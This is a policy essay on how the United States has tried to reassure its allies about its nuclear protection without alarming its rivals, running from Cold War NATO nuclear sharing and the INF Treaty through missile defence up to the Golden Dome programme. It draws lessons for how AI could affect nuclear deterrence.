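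All this was meant to assure the allies, but Gavin argues that Soviet leaders saw Washington letting West Germany get access to nuclear weapons within living memory of the German invasion of their country. On his account, Khrushchev started the crisis over West Berlin in 1958 to stop this, and sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to draw attention to the same grievance. Gavin calls the years from 1958 to 1962 the most perilous of the nuclear age. If he is right, an attempt to assure one ally severely damaged reassurance of the Soviet Union.

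But Khrushchev had other reasons to press on Berlin. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them through the city's open border, and Soviet success with rockets made him bolder. Gavin himself also mentions the wish to protect Cuba and Soviet anger about the missiles in Turkey. West German access probably aggravated a crisis that would have happened in some form anyway.

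The settlement over Cuba shows more plainly how reassuring a rival can conflict with assuring allies. Kennedy privately promised to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which helped Khrushchev back down. He insisted on keeping the promise secret because the allies might have concluded that Washington had traded away their protection for its own safety.

### De Gaulle's question

In Paris in 1961, France's president, Charles de Gaulle, told Kennedy why he doubted the guarantee. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, de Gaulle said that NATO dated from a time when the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons. Because each superpower could now destroy the other, he argued, an American president would find it extremely difficult to use nuclear weapons unless American territory was directly threatened.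 He added that a war limited to short-range nuclear weapons would lay waste to Western and Central Europe while leaving Russia and the United States unscathed. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, his foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, called the strategy of nuclear retaliation for Europe "entirely unrealistic" now that the American lead had gone.

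Kennedy answered that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, and that Washington kept troops in Europe so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on Americans. De Gaulle replied, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," and asked whether anyone could be certain.

Kennedy asked de Gaulle how France, once it had its own weapons, would convince the Germans that it would use them on Germany's behalf. De Gaulle could say only that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. This was a weak answer, because a French president with Paris at stake would face the same choice as an American president with New York at stake. A national force might settle France's doubts about the American guarantee, but West Germany, Italy and Turkey still depended on it. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, went on to build its own force, and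 in 1966 de Gaulle took French troops out of NATO's integrated command.

Kennedy also wanted to raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Some American battalions in Europe had them, and he feared that a local clash, for example over Berlin, could turn nuclear before Washington had decided that it should. He therefore wanted tighter control of the weapons and stronger conventional forces. This would have made an accidental war less likely, which was in everyone's interest, including Moscow's. But to de Gaulle it meant that the Americans had decided not to answer some attacks with nuclear weapons and would not tell him which ones. The new strategy, called "flexible response", allowed NATO to meet an attack with the same kind of force and to escalate deliberately if that failed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, presented it to the allies in 1962. Helmut Schmidt, later West Germany's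 chancellor, recalled in his 1985 Tanner Lectures that they took five more years to agree to it.

### From a shared fleet to a seat at the table

In the same conversation, Kennedy raised the idea of transferring some American weapons to NATO. The idea grew into the multilateral force, a proposed fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several countries. The allies would share in owning and running the fleet, and the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

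That veto undermined the plan, because an ally that doubted that a president would fire missiles from Nebraska had no reason to think he would release missiles at sea. Giving up the veto would have let other governments start a nuclear war and confirmed Soviet fears about Germany. Britain proposed an Atlantic nuclear force as an alternative, but NATO approved neither plan in 1965, according to the Office of the Historian.

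McNamara then suggested that a small group of defence ministers should discuss how the alliance would use nuclear weapons. This led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO dates to December 1966. At its first meeting, in April 1967, ministers from seven countries reviewed the Soviet threat and the plans for meeting it. NATO (1967) reported that they judged the existing strategic forces adequate. Healey attended for Britain and heard McNamara explain forces whose details Washington had once kept largely to itself. *A Nuclear Education*, a history of the group's origins, finds that American officials had gradually realized that some of NATO's worst tensions came from the allies' ignorance of how large the American arsenal was and what it was for.

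According to *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*, the Americans also wanted the group to prevent new nuclear arsenals in Europe, above all in West Germany. There is some evidence that it helped. In the secret memorandum *INR Thomas L Hughes to the Secretary*, Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, reported that since the spring of 1965 the West Germans had been pressing less and less urgently for a "hardware solution", meaning a share in owning and perhaps controlling nuclear weapons. He attributed this partly to the committee where they could now voice their concerns, and partly to the suspension of talks on the shared fleet and the distraction of France's quarrel with NATO.

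Dropping the fleet also helped the United States negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), from a Russian research institute, says that the two countries' differences over the transit and control of nuclear weapons stalled the talks for almost three years. Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) concludes that the superpowers eventually cooperated closely to write a text that would be compatible with NATO's existing arrangements. Countries began signing the treaty in 1968, and West Germany signed in 1969.

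Washington had thus improved assurance and reassurance at the same time, by giving the allies information and a voice in planning, which they wanted, without adding a weapon that threatened the Soviet Union. This did not settle de Gaulle's question, since an American president would still decide alone whether to fire. But for about a decade the allies, apart from France, found the arrangement tolerable.

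### Parity and the SS-20

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in intercontinental weapons. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, recognized this by capping both sides' missile launchers. The agreement reassured Moscow, but West German leaders came to see a danger in it. In May 1977 Schmidt, by then chancellor, told NATO's council that the SALT process might paralyse the superpowers' central strategic forces (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Missiles in Europe*). In a speech in London that October, he argued publicly that if those forces cancelled each other out, the imbalances within Europe would matter more.

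The imbalances were growing as the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. Cary (2019), in *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement*, writes that it could hit European targets in six minutes, and that the Soviets fielded nearly 400 before the West installed a single comparable weapon in Western Europe. The fear, known as decoupling, was that if a president would not risk an American city to save a German one, Moscow might be able to blackmail Bonn. Gavin thinks the United States could not credibly have assured its allies while simply accepting parity, and offers this as a reason it began spending heavily on fast, accurate and stealthy weapons soon after signing agreements that seemed to accept its own vulnerability.

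At first, American officials did not think Europe needed new missiles. Declassified papers in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr 2009) show them telling West German diplomats in 1978 that the strategic situation had not fundamentally changed, only perceptions of it. Walter Stützle, a senior West German defence official, replied that "reality was changed". British diplomats thought the Germans had overreacted but supported new missiles anyway, to avoid a "problem of confidence". A State Department briefing observed that West Germany might never be wholly satisfied with American guarantees and had always needed periodic reassurance, some of it "in concrete form".

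The Germans were also hard to satisfy because they did not want to stand out. They would accept more ground-based nuclear systems only if other NATO countries did too. The German diplomat Klaus Blech said the eternal problem was that his country "had to be strong enough to beat Russians, but weaker than Luxembourg".

In its dual-track decision of 12 December 1979, the alliance agreed to deploy new American missiles and to offer negotiations at the same time. NATO (1979) specified 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. Washington would also withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe and propose equal limits on both sides' land-based missiles of this type.

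Planners expected the Soviet Union to have 3,900 warheads on comparable forces by the mid-1980s, and they chose not to match that number. Burr cites the historian Raymond Garthoff's explanation that an equal force in Europe might have implied that NATO could fight a nuclear war there without the American intercontinental arsenal, which the allies feared. A smaller force would run out, and the president would then have to use the rest of the American arsenal. Hansard records a speaker in the House of Lords similarly arguing in June 1979 that NATO did not need to mirror Soviet forces because a limited number of weapons would link Europe to the American arsenal.

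The missiles could also reach Soviet territory from Western Europe, so the Soviet Union could not count on being spared in a European war. This reassured the allies and threatened Soviet leaders. The United States could not have removed the threat to the Soviet Union without also removing most of the reassurance to West Germany.

Soviet intentions were probably less aggressive than the West Germans believed. Arva Floyd, an analyst at the State Department, argued in 1979 that Soviet planners saw the SS-20 as a backup for destroying NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if a conventional air offensive fell short. Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War described it as a replacement for obsolete missiles. One general said that it let Moscow hold all of Europe hostage, though Burr suspects him of exaggerating in hindsight. The general also admitted that he and his colleagues had not foreseen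 some of the consequences. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also underestimated NATO's reaction and did not believe that the alliance would go through with its own deployment.

### Pershing II and the Able Archer dispute

Pershing II worried Soviet commanders more than the slower cruise missiles did. NATO's planners valued its ability to strike "time-urgent targets". Burr takes this to mean Soviet missile sites, and thinks the planners may have contemplated pre-emptive options. Soviet officials feared that the missile could reach command posts around Moscow in less than ten minutes, before their leaders could order retaliation. The United States gave its range as about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet analysts cautiously assumed it was longer.

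In November 1983, shortly before the first of these missiles arrived, NATO staffs practised the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise ended on the morning of 11 November with a further round of simulated nuclear strikes, according to the after-action report that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published in Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013). The Archive says that some people in the Soviet Union were readying nuclear forces at that moment in case a real first strike was coming, and that there was a danger of nuclear war through miscalculation.

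Historians dispute whether the two sides came close to war in November 1983. In 1990 a board that advised President George H. W. Bush on intelligence concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. It gave weight to reports that the Soviets had put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. But the CIA had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, and the historian Simon Miles reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. An alert at a few airfields shows that some commanders took precautions, but it doesn't show that the leadership expected an attack. On the available evidence, a near-war is possible but unproved.

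The smaller claim, that the Soviets feared a surprise attack more than Washington had realized, has better support. Soviet intelligence had run a programme to look for signs of one since 1981. A week after the exercise ended, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them no one in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably warmer speech about them. No Pershing II was in place during the exercise, so any fear the missiles caused that autumn came from the plan to deploy them.

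Although the missiles assured West European governments, they frightened much of the public. Many people feared entrapment, believing the missiles would make their country a target in a war between the superpowers, and the protests were some of the largest of the Cold War. Much of Schmidt's own Social Democratic Party came to oppose the deployment he had helped bring about, and Cary considers this a large part of why his government fell in 1982. His successor, Helmut Kohl, went ahead with the deployment.

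### Reykjavik and the zero option

In 1979 the Dutch and West German governments wanted NATO to say openly that it might deploy nothing if the Soviets gave up all their intermediate-range missiles. Carter's officials resisted, fearing that unrealistic hopes would stop the deployment. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment on those terms, and critics dismissed the offer as unserious because only the Soviets had any such missiles to give up. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had privately expected that a Soviet refusal would leave the Europeans no alternative to the new missiles. The Soviets refused, and they walked out of the talks when deployment began in November 1983. Burr thinks NATO's planners were mistaken in predicting that the deployments would push Moscow into serious negotiations.

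Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was willing to go much further. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and halve their strategic arsenals within five years. Reagan offered to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years, and at one point they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. The talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory.

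European governments were appalled that Reagan had come so close to agreeing to eliminate ballistic missiles without consulting them. Western Europe would have faced larger Soviet conventional forces with much less American nuclear power behind it. Britain was also about to base its own deterrent on Trident, a ballistic missile that it was buying from the United States. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, later wrote that she felt as if there had been an earthquake beneath her feet. She flew to Camp David in November, where she and Reagan agreed on a joint statement that did not mention eliminating ballistic missiles. It gave priority to an agreement on intermediate-range missiles and a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons, confirmed American support for Trident and repeated that NATO would continue to need nuclear weapons.

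Reagan's allies lost confidence in him within days of his generous offer to Gorbachev, although no weapon had moved and no technology had changed. The European record has no clearer example of Snyder's point that reassuring an opponent can frighten an ally. But the offer also took the allies by surprise, and it is hard to say whether the surprise or the size of the offer upset them more.

The allies' response to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 suggests that surprise was a large part of their earlier alarm. The treaty removed the missiles that Schmidt's government had asked for. Some people objected, including NATO's supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers, and some West Germans worried that the shorter-range weapons left behind would fall mainly on German soil. But the allied governments accepted the treaty, because they had been discussing a zero outcome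 for eight years and had promised their voters that they would negotiate.

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the destruction of the other's missiles. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated almost 2,700, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. This removed both the Pershing II missiles that Moscow feared and the SS-20s that Bonn feared. Many participants, including Gorbachev, thought the 1979 decision had helped end the Cold War, but Willy Brandt, Schmidt's predecessor as chancellor, disagreed. In any case, the negotiations achieved nothing for years until the Soviet Union had a new leader, a change NATO had not brought about.

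### What carries over to AI

The European record supports the claim that the tasks conflict, but not quite in the way the five-step argument describes. De Gaulle and Schmidt both made the argument's first point, that a protector with vulnerable cities makes a less believable promise. But the record also supports Glaser and Fetter's view that American governments could repair the promise without making their own cities safe. Weapons on allied soil alarmed Moscow, but the planning talks did not. How much the weapons contributed to the Berlin crisis remains uncertain.

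Allies also reacted to their own beliefs about the balance, whatever American officials thought. In 1978 the American and West German governments could not agree on whether the balance had really changed, and the alliance later deployed the missiles partly to reassure West Germany. An AI advance with an unclear military effect could cause the same disagreement. In that case, the Nuclear Planning Group is probably the most useful precedent, because it cost little and threatened nobody. The United States set up a similar body with South Korea, the Nuclear Consultative Group, in 2023.

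The comparison is weakest on verification. American satellites could spot SS-20 bases under construction, and White House official David Aaron told the allies about newly discovered bases during the talks of November 1979. The INF Treaty worked because inspectors could count launchers and see them cut up. Inspectors could not count software for finding submarines in the same way, because an engineer can copy it in seconds and a much improved version looks the same from outside as the old one.

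NATO also had four years between its decision to deploy missiles and their arrival, which gave governments time to consult one another and the United States and the Soviet Union time to negotiate. AI software, by contrast, may improve within months. Militaries take longer to adopt it, as Perry World House argues, but a rival may see no sign of their progress until the system works.

Pershing II threatened Soviet command posts and missile sites but not submarines, so a rival may respond more strongly to an AI system that exposed its submarines than the Soviet Union did to Pershing II.

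Finally, the United States had one main rival in the Cold War and now has two. Writing as an analyst at US Strategic Command, Bradley (2024) worries in *Preventing the Nuclear Jungle* that Russia or China could exploit an American war with the other, leading allies in both Europe and Asia to doubt that the United States could come to their aid. Reassurance also becomes harder, because a limit that satisfies Moscow may not satisfy Beijing. A hint of this problem appeared in the 1980s, when the Soviets could have moved their mobile SS-20s to Siberia and aimed them at Japan. The INF Treaty addressed that by banning the missiles everywhere, but it could not bind China, which never signed. When President Donald Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019, he blamed Russian violations, but his officials also complained that China had been free to build missiles the treaty denied to the United States.

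## Missile defence from the 1972 treaty to Golden Dome

NATO's Pershing II missiles alarmed Moscow because they could hit Soviet command posts. Interceptors cannot destroy a command post or a city, yet rivals have protested against them for half a century. Interceptors are meant to make a missile attack less likely to succeed, which makes them the closest precedent for a technology that shifts the offence-defence balance.

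Some arithmetic explains the protests. Suppose a state has 200 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting its target. If a rival launches 1,000 warheads, the state can fire at 200 of them and destroy about 100. The other 900 arrive, so the defence is nearly worthless. But if the state strikes first and only 40 of the rival's warheads survive, it can fire five interceptors at each. The chance that all five miss is one in 32, so only about one warhead arrives. The formula for arriving warheads treated the share that defences stop as fixed, but in practice that share rises as the attack gets smaller, which makes an imperfect defence far more useful to a state that has struck first.

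The example overstates the defender's chances, because a good decoy could fool all five interceptors at once. A cautious rival, however, would not count on that.

### The ABM Treaty of 1972

In 1967 Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only drive the other side to build more missiles. Kosygin did not see why anyone should restrict weapons that save lives. Soviet leaders changed their minds within a few years, partly because the Americans had begun building defences of their own. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972.

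The 1972 treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Neither side could defend its territory as a whole, or test interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them of little use for guiding interceptors. The treaty let each side protect its leaders or the missiles it would use to retaliate, while nearly all its cities stayed exposed. The Soviet Union kept a site around Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

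Each government could check the other's compliance because a national defence needed very large radars that took years to build. American satellites found one in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior, where the treaty did not allow it. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

Among American allies, Britain and France gained most from the treaty, because their forces were so small. Britain usually had one or two submarines on patrol, each with 16 Polaris missiles carrying three warheads apiece. A nationwide Soviet defence might have stopped nearly all of them. Even the single permitted site worried the British government, which spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret programme to add decoys that would help warheads get past Moscow's interceptors. Chevaline is the clearest case of a nuclear power responding to missile defence, since it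 had no other purpose.

Competition in offensive weapons continued after the treaty, although some of its supporters had hoped it would end. The United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. It continued after the treaty removed that reason, and the Soviet Union followed. Military planners also wanted the extra warheads to cover more targets, including the other side's silos.

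### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Reagan acknowledged in the same speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of "an aggressive policy". Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union.

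Reagan later offered to share SDI technology with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev did not believe him. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The talks there broke down over SDI.

West European governments feared decoupling, because a shield against intercontinental missiles would do little about the shorter-range weapons aimed at Europe and might make Americans safe while Europeans remained exposed. American officials replied that a less vulnerable United States would be a more dependable protector. Britain and France also worried that a Soviet shield built in response would make their own missiles useless. In December 1984 Margaret Thatcher got Reagan to agree that any deployment would have to be negotiated because of the ABM Treaty. President François Mitterrand kept the French government out of the programme.

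All these governments were reacting to a weapon that did not exist. The Clinton administration ended the project after ten years and $30 billion, according to *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. Rivals may also react to an AI system before it exists.

But SDI did not block arms control permanently. Soviet scientists, among them the physicist Andrei Sakharov, argued that cheap countermeasures would defeat it, and in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making the INF Treaty conditional on limits to SDI. The two countries signed the treaty that year and another on strategic weapons in 1991. Some American officials have credited SDI with forcing Soviet concessions. The Soviet economy and a new leadership explain the concessions at least as well, and they came as Moscow's fear of SDI was fading.

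### The American withdrawal of 2002

By the late 1990s Washington was more worried about North Korea and Iran than about Russia. In 1999 President Bill Clinton signed a law committing the United States to a limited national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Russia threatened to leave other arms-reduction agreements if the system went ahead, according to Fox News' *report warns of high cost of national missile defense*. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

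Russia carried out its threat the next day by renouncing START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. This mattered less than it seemed to, because START II had never entered into force. Three weeks earlier, Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed another treaty to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Putin called the US withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Critics had predicted a prompt arms race, but both arsenals went on shrinking for years.

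The longer-term reaction is harder to judge. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target after release from an intercontinental missile, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences. The US system then had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to fire four at each of eleven warheads. Russia had well over a thousand warheads, so its planners could only have been worried about what the system might become.

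That motive fits Avangard and Burevestnik, but not everything Putin presented. The Sarmat intercontinental missile replaces an ageing Soviet one, and Kinzhal is an air-launched regional missile that Russia has since fired at Ukraine. Soviet engineers had also been working on gliders in the 1980s, with SDI in mind. The withdrawal probably gave these projects money and a public justification, but some would have gone ahead without it.

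For allies, the most important result was a plan to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, officially against Iran. Polish leaders cared less about Iranian missiles than about having Americans on Polish soil. Russia threatened to station Iskander short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory on Poland's border. When President Barack Obama replaced the plan in 2009 with one that relied at first on ships, many Poles saw a concession to Moscow, even though the new interceptors suited the Iranian threat better. Russia eventually sent the Iskanders to Kaliningrad anyway, but it was also giving them to missile brigades across its army, so the interceptors cannot be the whole reason.

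### THAAD in South Korea

In July 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and a series of missile launches, the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy a battery of THAAD interceptors. The battery was meant to protect American bases and much of the southern half of the country, but greater Seoul lay largely outside its range.

China objected mainly to the radar. Chinese officials said it could see deep into their territory, and Chinese analysts feared it could help American interceptors tell real warheads from decoys. The United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan, and China had not punished Japan for them. China may have treated South Korea differently partly because it thought it could still change Seoul's mind.

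China responded with economic pressure on South Korea, the American ally hosting the THAAD battery. Chinese authorities stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that had provided the land for the battery. The number of Chinese visitors fell from about eight million in 2016 to about four million in 2017. South Korea kept the first battery, but in October 2017 its government said that it was not considering more, would not join an American missile defence network and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance.

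The THAAD deployment was a visible American commitment, but South Koreans also learned from it that the United States would not protect them from China's economic retaliation. President Trump added to the damage in April 2017 by saying that South Korea should pay $1 billion for the system. The retaliation was clearly a response to THAAD, because the measures singled out Lotte and eased after the October statement, but no change in China's nuclear forces can be traced to THAAD alone.

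### Golden Dome's aims and cost

All these systems were small or never built. Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025 called for a much larger defence, against missiles of every kind from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". It also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which joins missile defence to counterforce in a single programme, now called Golden Dome. The order still aimed to guarantee the American second strike, a goal the ABM Treaty's negotiators would have recognized.

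The Pentagon has since narrowed the first stage. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing sensors and interceptors. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers.

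A missile shield that protects leaders in Washington defends the US ability to retaliate, but it could also weaken a rival's deterrent. A strike on Washington might involve only a handful of missiles, and a shield able to stop those arriving without warning would also be suited to stopping a small retaliatory strike by a rival. To judge that risk, the rival would need to know which cities the interceptors could cover, and the Pentagon has not published its design.

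Orbiting interceptors are the most contested part of Golden Dome. They would hit missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when the engines are burning and the warheads and decoys have not yet separated. Satellites in low orbit pass over a launch site quickly, so a country needs a great many to keep a few within reach. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, based its own design on the executive order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that this design has 7,800 satellites to engage about ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time, or about 780 satellites per missile.

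Each interceptor satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would mean buying the full set four times, for $686 billion. That is most of the $743 billion that CBO assigns to this layer. CBO puts the whole system at $1.2 trillion. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has estimated between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the orbiting interceptors.

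Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. He says outsiders are pricing a system he does not intend to build. That may be true, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has also told lawmakers he will not put the orbiting interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. Twelve companies are developing prototypes. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists flight tests from 2027, a final test against a missile in flight in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030.

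Funding is a more immediate problem. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025 through a one-off budget law. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million in ordinary funds, but $17.1 billion through another such law, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Senate appropriators responded in November with a bill that would add $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and require an independent cost estimate. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports doubts that the programme will survive, given its association with one president.

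### What AI is supposed to do

A shield of this kind has to combine data from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys, decide which interceptor should fire at which target and check whether it hit. In the boost phase, it has only minutes to do all this. According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, an operations officer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wants a network that responds in milliseconds and does not depend on decisions at human speed. *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that the US Army also hopes AI will reduce the number of people needed to run the system. Guetlein counts AI among the technologies that could lower the cost of each interception, which would have to fall for interceptors to become cheaper than the missiles they stop.

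The programme had run two major tests by August 2026. Guetlein has said little about the first, in autumn 2025, except that it hit its target. The second took place in June 2026 at White Sands in New Mexico, where, according to defence secretary Pete Hegseth, an autonomous system found, targeted and destroyed every incoming drone and cruise missile (Defense Daily, *Guetlein*, 2026). Guetlein's deputy said the tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

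These are real results for automated battle management, but they are weak evidence about defence against intercontinental missiles, whose warheads fly many times faster than drones and can travel among decoys. Better AI would matter most to China and Russia if it helped defences tell warheads from decoys, because decoys are their cheapest countermeasure. Outsiders would also find this improvement the hardest to see, because it would be in software.

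### How rivals and allies have responded

Xi Jinping and Putin condemned the programme in a joint statement in May 2025 and again in May 2026. The second time, they called it an "obvious threat to strategic stability" and objected to its plans for destroying missiles "before they are launched", according to TimesLIVE's *US 'Golden Dome' plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026). Their complaint that it breaks the link between offensive and defensive weapons repeats an argument McNamara made in 1967, which a Soviet premier rejected.

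Critics have long predicted that better American defences would make rivals expand their forces and refuse arms control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, warned of both during Joe Biden's presidency. Rivals have since done both, but Golden Dome explains little of either so far. China was already building hundreds of new missile silos in 2021, four years before Trump's order. Earlier American defences may have been one reason.

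New START's end does not fit the prediction well either. In September 2025, eight months after the order, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Washington did not respond, according to Japan Today's *Xi and Putin unite to criticize U.S*. But Putin also warned that interceptors in space could undo his offer, so missile defence may matter more to the next treaty than it did to the end of New START.

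China has refused three-way talks on nuclear reductions since Trump's first term, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. It still refused in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and repeated that nuclear war must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the vow as recycled from Reagan and Gorbachev. But the trip raised new questions among American allies about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin.

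Those allies have responded differently to Golden Dome. Canada, which lies under the shortest path for missiles from Russia or China, declined to join the earlier American system in 2005, but Mark Carney's government was willing to discuss Golden Dome. In May 2025 Trump named a price of $61 billion, to be waived if Canada became the 51st state, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations compared the offer to a protection racket. Japan was the most receptive. It was already developing an interceptor for hypersonic gliders with the United States, and its leaders showed interest in a wider role. South Korea was more guarded because it had its own missile defence system and its companies had lost money over THAAD in recent years.

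After Russia invaded Ukraine, European governments began buying their own defences against Russian missiles. Their quarrel with Golden Dome was over Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. In January 2026 Trump cited the programme as a reason why the United States needed the island. American forces already operated a missile-warning radar there under an agreement with Denmark, so the shield did not require annexation. Trump was using a project that might have strengthened the American guarantee to Europe as a pretext for threatening a European ally.

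Allies also have a more practical concern about supply. CBO's design would place THAAD, Patriot and SM-6 interceptors at 35 sites in the United States. Allies rely on the same kinds of weapon, and the war with Iran has used up many of them. Until factories can make far more, American cities will compete for interceptors with allied cities such as Warsaw and Tokyo. Guetlein told the Senate in April 2026 that the system would "eventually" include capabilities developed by allies (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026), a word that might worry allies who are already anxious.

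### Whether a limited shield is possible

The best argument for Golden Dome is the threat from North Korea. The US Defense Intelligence Agency expects North Korea to have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites this figure to argue that the present system is inadequate. A working shield would also give South Koreans and Japanese one less reason to doubt America's promise to defend them. CBO thinks its own design could fully engage an attack from a country like North Korea.

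Guetlein adds that defences make an attacker doubt that a strike would work and give a president more time to decide. Critics usually give the second point too little attention. A president who can stop one missile, perhaps launched by accident, does not have to retaliate before knowing what happened.

The case is much weaker against Russia or China. CBO concluded that a full-scale attack would overwhelm its design, and that the shield might encourage a rival to launch a large attack because a small one would fail. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, points out that long-range interceptors have failed many tests that were easier than a real attack. Yet in April 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, spoke of an "impenetrable shield" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Such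 promises make planning harder for China, whose planners cannot safely dismiss them as salesmanship.

A shield that stopped North Korea's missiles without weakening China's deterrent could satisfy both the United States and China, but it would be difficult to build. In 2016, Glaser and Fetter expected China to retaliate with about 20 missiles, fewer than the 50 that North Korea may have by 2035. A shield big enough for North Korea would therefore have worried China. China's larger arsenal eases the problem, since more of its missiles would survive a first strike, but the problem would return if the United States got better at finding mobile launchers.

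The location of interceptors can make them less threatening to China. Interceptors on ships or land near North Korea could reach its missiles soon after launch but would be too far from silos in western China to catch missiles flying north over the Arctic. Orbiting interceptors pass over both countries, so they don't offer China the same reassurance. A government that wanted protection from North Korea without alarming China would start with interceptors near North Korea and treat orbiting ones as something to bargain over.

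## Whether AI can put hidden nuclear forces at risk

China can tolerate a limited American missile shield only while most Chinese missiles would survive a first strike. They would survive because the United States cannot find China's submarines and mobile launchers, or cannot destroy its silos before their missiles launch. Russia and the United States depend on the same protection. The claim that an AI arms race will set deterrence, assurance and reassurance against one another assumes that AI can remove this protection, or at least that governments will believe it can.

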